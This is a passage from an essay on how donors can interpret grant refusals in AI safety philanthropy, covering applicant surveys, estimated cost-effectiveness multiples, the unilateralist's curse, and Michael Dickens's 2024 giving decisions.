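Applicants could help by publishing complete records of their funding applications. The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, does this in part. It publishes *Unsuccessful applications* alongside its successful ones, including attempts to get money from the FTX Future Fund and the Sloan Foundation. If an appeal listed every funder the organization had approached, with dates and outcomes, a donor could tell whether the refusal it emphasized was one of two or one of twelve. But the organizations most willing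 to do this may be the least likely to mislead donors.

### Surveying every applicant

Some foundations already ask applicants about their experience. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Application Processes* contains 1-to-7 ratings of its selection process, including how well applicants thought the foundation understood their goals. A survey about refusals in AI safety would have to include the people funders turned down, and those whose organizations had since closed.

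Several funders could give an independent researcher their full lists of applicants for one year. The researcher would ask a random sample of applicants, in confidence, what they had requested, what reason the funder had given, what they believed the real reason was, and whether they had found other money or appealed to the public. The funders would privately record their own reasons for the same cases. Comparing the answers would show how often applicants were right about the funder's reasons. The survey would also measure the share of refused applicants that appeal to the public, which is needed to correct a count of public appeals.

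The sample would not have to be large. If 20 percent of 100 randomly chosen refused applicants had appealed, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Sampling 100 in each field would be enough to distinguish a field where half of refused applicants appeal from one where 5 percent do. A low response rate would be a bigger problem than a small sample, because applicants who feared a funder might also distrust a survey that used the funder's list.

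A researcher would have to look beyond applicants to learn about projects that nobody proposed. One option would be to ask recent graduates of AI safety training programs which projects they considered starting, which they dropped, and whether they dropped them because they expected no one to fund them.

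## What a refusal says about the value of giving

Knowing exactly why a funder turned a project down doesn't settle whether a donor should give to it, because a refusal can be a reason to give or a reason not to. Moskovitz left the rationality community while allowing that it might have positive expected value. If such a policy leaves good projects unfunded, a new donor has better projects to choose from than usual. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down AI Safety Camp because the fund's grantmaker thought the camp's project leaders had become weaker, and a donor who trusts his judgment should think less of the camp.

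### What the exclusions are worth to other donors

Todd estimates that many groups on his list had access to only about 25 percent of the field's philanthropic money. He also estimates that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round, presumably compared with groups that Good Ventures would fund. If that is right, a donor who gave to the best of the groups that narrowly missed out would do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar.

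He did not explain how he reached either number. By his account, Good Ventures supplied more than half of the money, so other donors supplied less than half. His 25 percent therefore implies that Good Ventures' share was closer to three-quarters, or that some other donors were also out of reach. He could draw on his experience as an SFF recommender to estimate the bar, but recommenders work from forecasts of what a grant will achieve.

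Being limited to a quarter of the money raises the bar for excluded groups only if they could use more than a quarter of it well. Suppose Good Ventures has $75 of every $100 and spends it only on groups it accepts, while other donors have $25 and can give to anyone. Suppose also that doubling the spending on either set of groups halves the value of the next dollar there. If the excluded groups have 20 percent of the field's good opportunities, other donors can give them $20 and spend the other $5 elsewhere, and the bar is the same for everyone. If the excluded groups have 40 percent, even the full $25 is too little. The next dollar is then worth 40/25 = 1.6 among the excluded groups and 60/75 = 0.8 among the rest, so the excluded groups face a bar twice as high.

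On these assumptions, Todd's range of 1.5 to 3 would require the excluded groups to have between a third and a half of the field's good opportunities. That is a large share, although his list was broad.

Todd was writing in a personal capacity and had no obvious financial stake, but he wanted more people to give, and some of the groups he suggested had just received SFF funding on his and his colleagues' advice. He also expected his estimate to become outdated, because he thought new donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. Moskovitz's 2026 gifts to MIRI and Lightcone fit that prediction, so a donor who applied the 2024 multiple to those two groups today would probably overrate them.

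### Two to five times as cost-effective

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically offer outside donors grants it believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gave four reasons but no calculation: some outstanding projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope, many groups need a wider range of funders, other donors can correct its blind spots, and the field has too little money. The last reason cannot explain the multiple, because a general shortage of money makes Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too.

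When a grantee caps Good Ventures' share of its funding at half, each outside dollar unlocks a matching dollar from Good Ventures, which may account for part of the multiple. Say a project does *v* units of good per dollar, and Good Ventures' dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere. The outside donor's dollar then adds 2*v* − 1 units. A project 1.5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant gives a multiple of 2, and one 3 times as good gives a multiple of 5. The projects might therefore be only 1.5 to 3 times as good, which is also Todd's range. If Good Ventures refuses to fund a group, there is no match, and an outside dollar adds only *v* units.

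The comparison is also with Good Ventures' marginal grants, the least valuable ones it still makes. A grant twice as good as those could be ordinary compared with its average grant.

Coefficient Giving was addressing people who might give $250,000 or more a year, and it wanted to advise them. A high multiple makes its advice look more valuable. But the claim is also slightly awkward for Coefficient Giving, because it means that its largest client, Good Ventures, is passing up better grants than some it makes.

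Todd and Coefficient Giving both compared what evaluators expected from projects, and neither checked what the funded projects had achieved. The figure of 2 to 5 times also applies to grants that Coefficient Giving's staff recommend, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a project they rejected.

Institutional funders can be wrong too. In the same article, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research, and said it was now catching up. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of this work in the meantime. The admission helps the article's case for more independent funders, but it is also embarrassing enough to be believable. A technical group that Open Philanthropy passed over in those years is worth reconsidering, though the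 admission doesn't show that any particular group should have had a grant.

### When every other funder has said no

To a hopeful donor, a project that several funders wrongly overlooked can look much like one they correctly rejected. The donor should worry about the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can start something alone, the person who starts it is usually the one with the highest opinion of it, and that opinion is likely to be too high.

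Suppose a campaign would do harm, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Each funder estimates the value honestly but makes a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so a single funder has a 16 percent chance of thinking the campaign is good. If *N* funders judge independently and any one of them can pay for it alone, the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*. That is about 50 percent with four funders and 75 percent with eight, so adding funders makes the mistake more likely even when all of them are unbiased and well-meaning.

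For most grants, 0 should stand for the funding bar. The only harm in funding a mediocre research project is losing the good the money could have done elsewhere. Advocacy can do more harm. Commenting on Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, the blogger Scott Alexander worried that campaigning for a pause would use up AI companies' goodwill toward safety work, and that the unilateralist's curse might damage the whole movement. He was undecided, but leaned toward supporting activism that achieved the most for the goodwill it used up. Green-Lowe later listed him among the eight funders that had turned CAIP down.

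One of several remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for each person to judge the project as if everyone else had decided against it, because their own decision matters only in that case. In their example, projects are worth 0 on average, and their values vary as much as the evaluators' errors do. With two evaluators, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. A donor approached after three other funders have refused should therefore want the project to look clearly better than the minimum they would otherwise accept.

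A count of evaluators should include only those who judged the project on its merits. Good Ventures doesn't count as an evaluator of Lightcone, because it could apply its exclusion of the rationality community without assessing Lightcone. Funders who repeated one another's opinion of CAIP should count as one evaluator.

The curse also works in reverse. If a project needs the consent of all four funders, the most pessimistic one decides, and a project with a true value of +1 will fail half the time. An organization that gets 80 percent of its budget from Good Ventures is close to this position, because one refusal can nearly shut it down even if every other funder likes its work. A donor who steps in may be correcting for excessive caution.

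Bostrom and colleagues conceded that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, although successes may be easier to remember than failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse affects every kind of decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that sufficiently rational people would adjust for it. A donor who has made that adjustment and still thinks the project is good has no further reason to hold back.

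### How much one refusal reveals

One careful refusal doesn't settle whether a project is worth funding, because evaluators in AI safety often disagree, as SFF's panels apparently did over PIBBSS in 2025. A year earlier Mikhail Samin, whose AI Safety and Governance Fund tests messages about the danger from AI, reported SFF's feedback on his project. Two recommenders had rated it positively. Another, who prioritized other groups, feared that it would swamp the effective altruism community with people who understood little of its thinking. Samin understood that the round had allocated him less than the speculation grant he already had, which from outside would have looked like a plain refusal.

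Some of the disagreement is about strategy, and more careful reviewing would not remove it. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was recommending seven AI policy groups in November 2024. Dickens reviewed 28 organizations that month, spending an hour or two on each, and three of those seven were his least favorite. He wanted campaigns to slow or pause AI, and he thought Founders Pledge gave too much weight to reputation and to building influence for later use. A refusal from either would mostly be evidence to a donor that the project did not fit that evaluator's strategy.

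When a funder refuses nearly everyone, a refusal reveals little about a project, even if the funder never makes a mistake. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are good, and a funder that can afford only 10 grants correctly picks the 10 best. Of the 90 it refuses, 40 are good, so a refusal lowers the chance that a project is good only from 50 to 44 percent. A donor who would be content with any good project therefore learns almost nothing from a refusal, though a donor who wants one of the 10 best can rule out all 90.

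Suppose the funder is less accurate, and only 4 of its 10 grants go to the 10 best applicants. The other 6 best applicants are among the 90 it refused. Each refused applicant then has about a 7 percent chance of being one of the best, down from 10 percent before the funder decided. Finding those 6 would take the donor a lot of work.

### How Michael Dickens used other funders' decisions

Dickens had $40,000 to give in 2024. As a rule of thumb, he did not want to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. His reason was that he was 80 percent confident it had bad judgment on AI policy, not that its grantees had enough money. He thought it favored groups that played down the risk of extinction and avoided groups that opposed AI companies.

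Neel Nanda found it bizarre to treat a grant as strong evidence against the organization that received it, since a funder with poor judgment will still sometimes pick good projects. He would have been more sympathetic to the argument that groups without Open Philanthropy's money were more neglected. Dickens replied that he took the funding as weak to moderate evidence that a group was following a strategy he did not expect to work. The funding hardly affected his choices, because he had looked directly at what each group did.

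He did treat neglect by institutional funders as a reason to give elsewhere. He favored protests partly because those funders disliked them, and planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, about a tenth of its annual spending. He also ranked CAIP just above Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, partly because he expected institutions to find CAIP's message harder to accept.

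Dickens ranked Palisade fourth on his list and described it as short of funds. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy then commented that the organization had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, which the grantmaker had investigated, and that it was good to see Dickens excited about the group too. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2024) lists the grant as $1,680,000, awarded in June 2024, five months before Dickens's post. So one of his favorite groups already had the backing that he treated as a bad sign, and it probably needed his money less than he thought. The grant was also a counterexample to his belief that Open Philanthropy would not support policy groups that put the risk of extinction first, although Open Philanthropy may have valued Palisade mainly for its research.

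He correctly guessed which group would struggle more. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2025) lists another $1,843,463 for Palisade in May 2025, the month CAIP made its last appeal. But his entire $40,000 would have kept CAIP going for only about nine days. When an organization needs $1.6 million and its large funders have left, a small gift may achieve very little unless other donors also give.

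Dickens and Todd also disagreed about whether the Center for AI Safety needed more money. Dickens noted that it had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy and classed it as good but not short of money. Todd wrote soon afterwards that it was getting no money from Open Philanthropy and could use more than the $2.7 million SFF had given it and its political arm. They could both be right about the facts, because Dickens was counting past grants and Todd was describing current support.

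### What to ask before giving

A donor can start by asking the organization:

- Which funders did you approach, and what did each one say, in its own words?
- Have any of them funded you before, and has any institution offered you money since you wrote the appeal?
- Who has looked closely at your work and thinks it is weak, and may I talk to them?
- What will you do with my gift if you don't raise the rest?

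And, with the organization's permission, the funder:

- Did anyone assess this project, or did a policy rule it out first?
- Would you fund it if it were twice as good, or if your staff had more time?
- Are you recommending it to other donors?
- Do you know of any harm it could do that the organization might not mention?

A funder may decline to answer, or may answer politely despite a low opinion of the project. A recommendation to other donors, such as Coefficient Giving's staff were making for Forethought, is better evidence than general praise. Donors who plan to give at least $250,000 a year can contact Coefficient Giving's partnerships team. Smaller donors can ask publicly under the appeal, which is how one reader learned that Good Ventures had declined to fund Forethought. Dickens learned about Palisade's grant because he had published his reasoning where a grantmaker could correct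 it.
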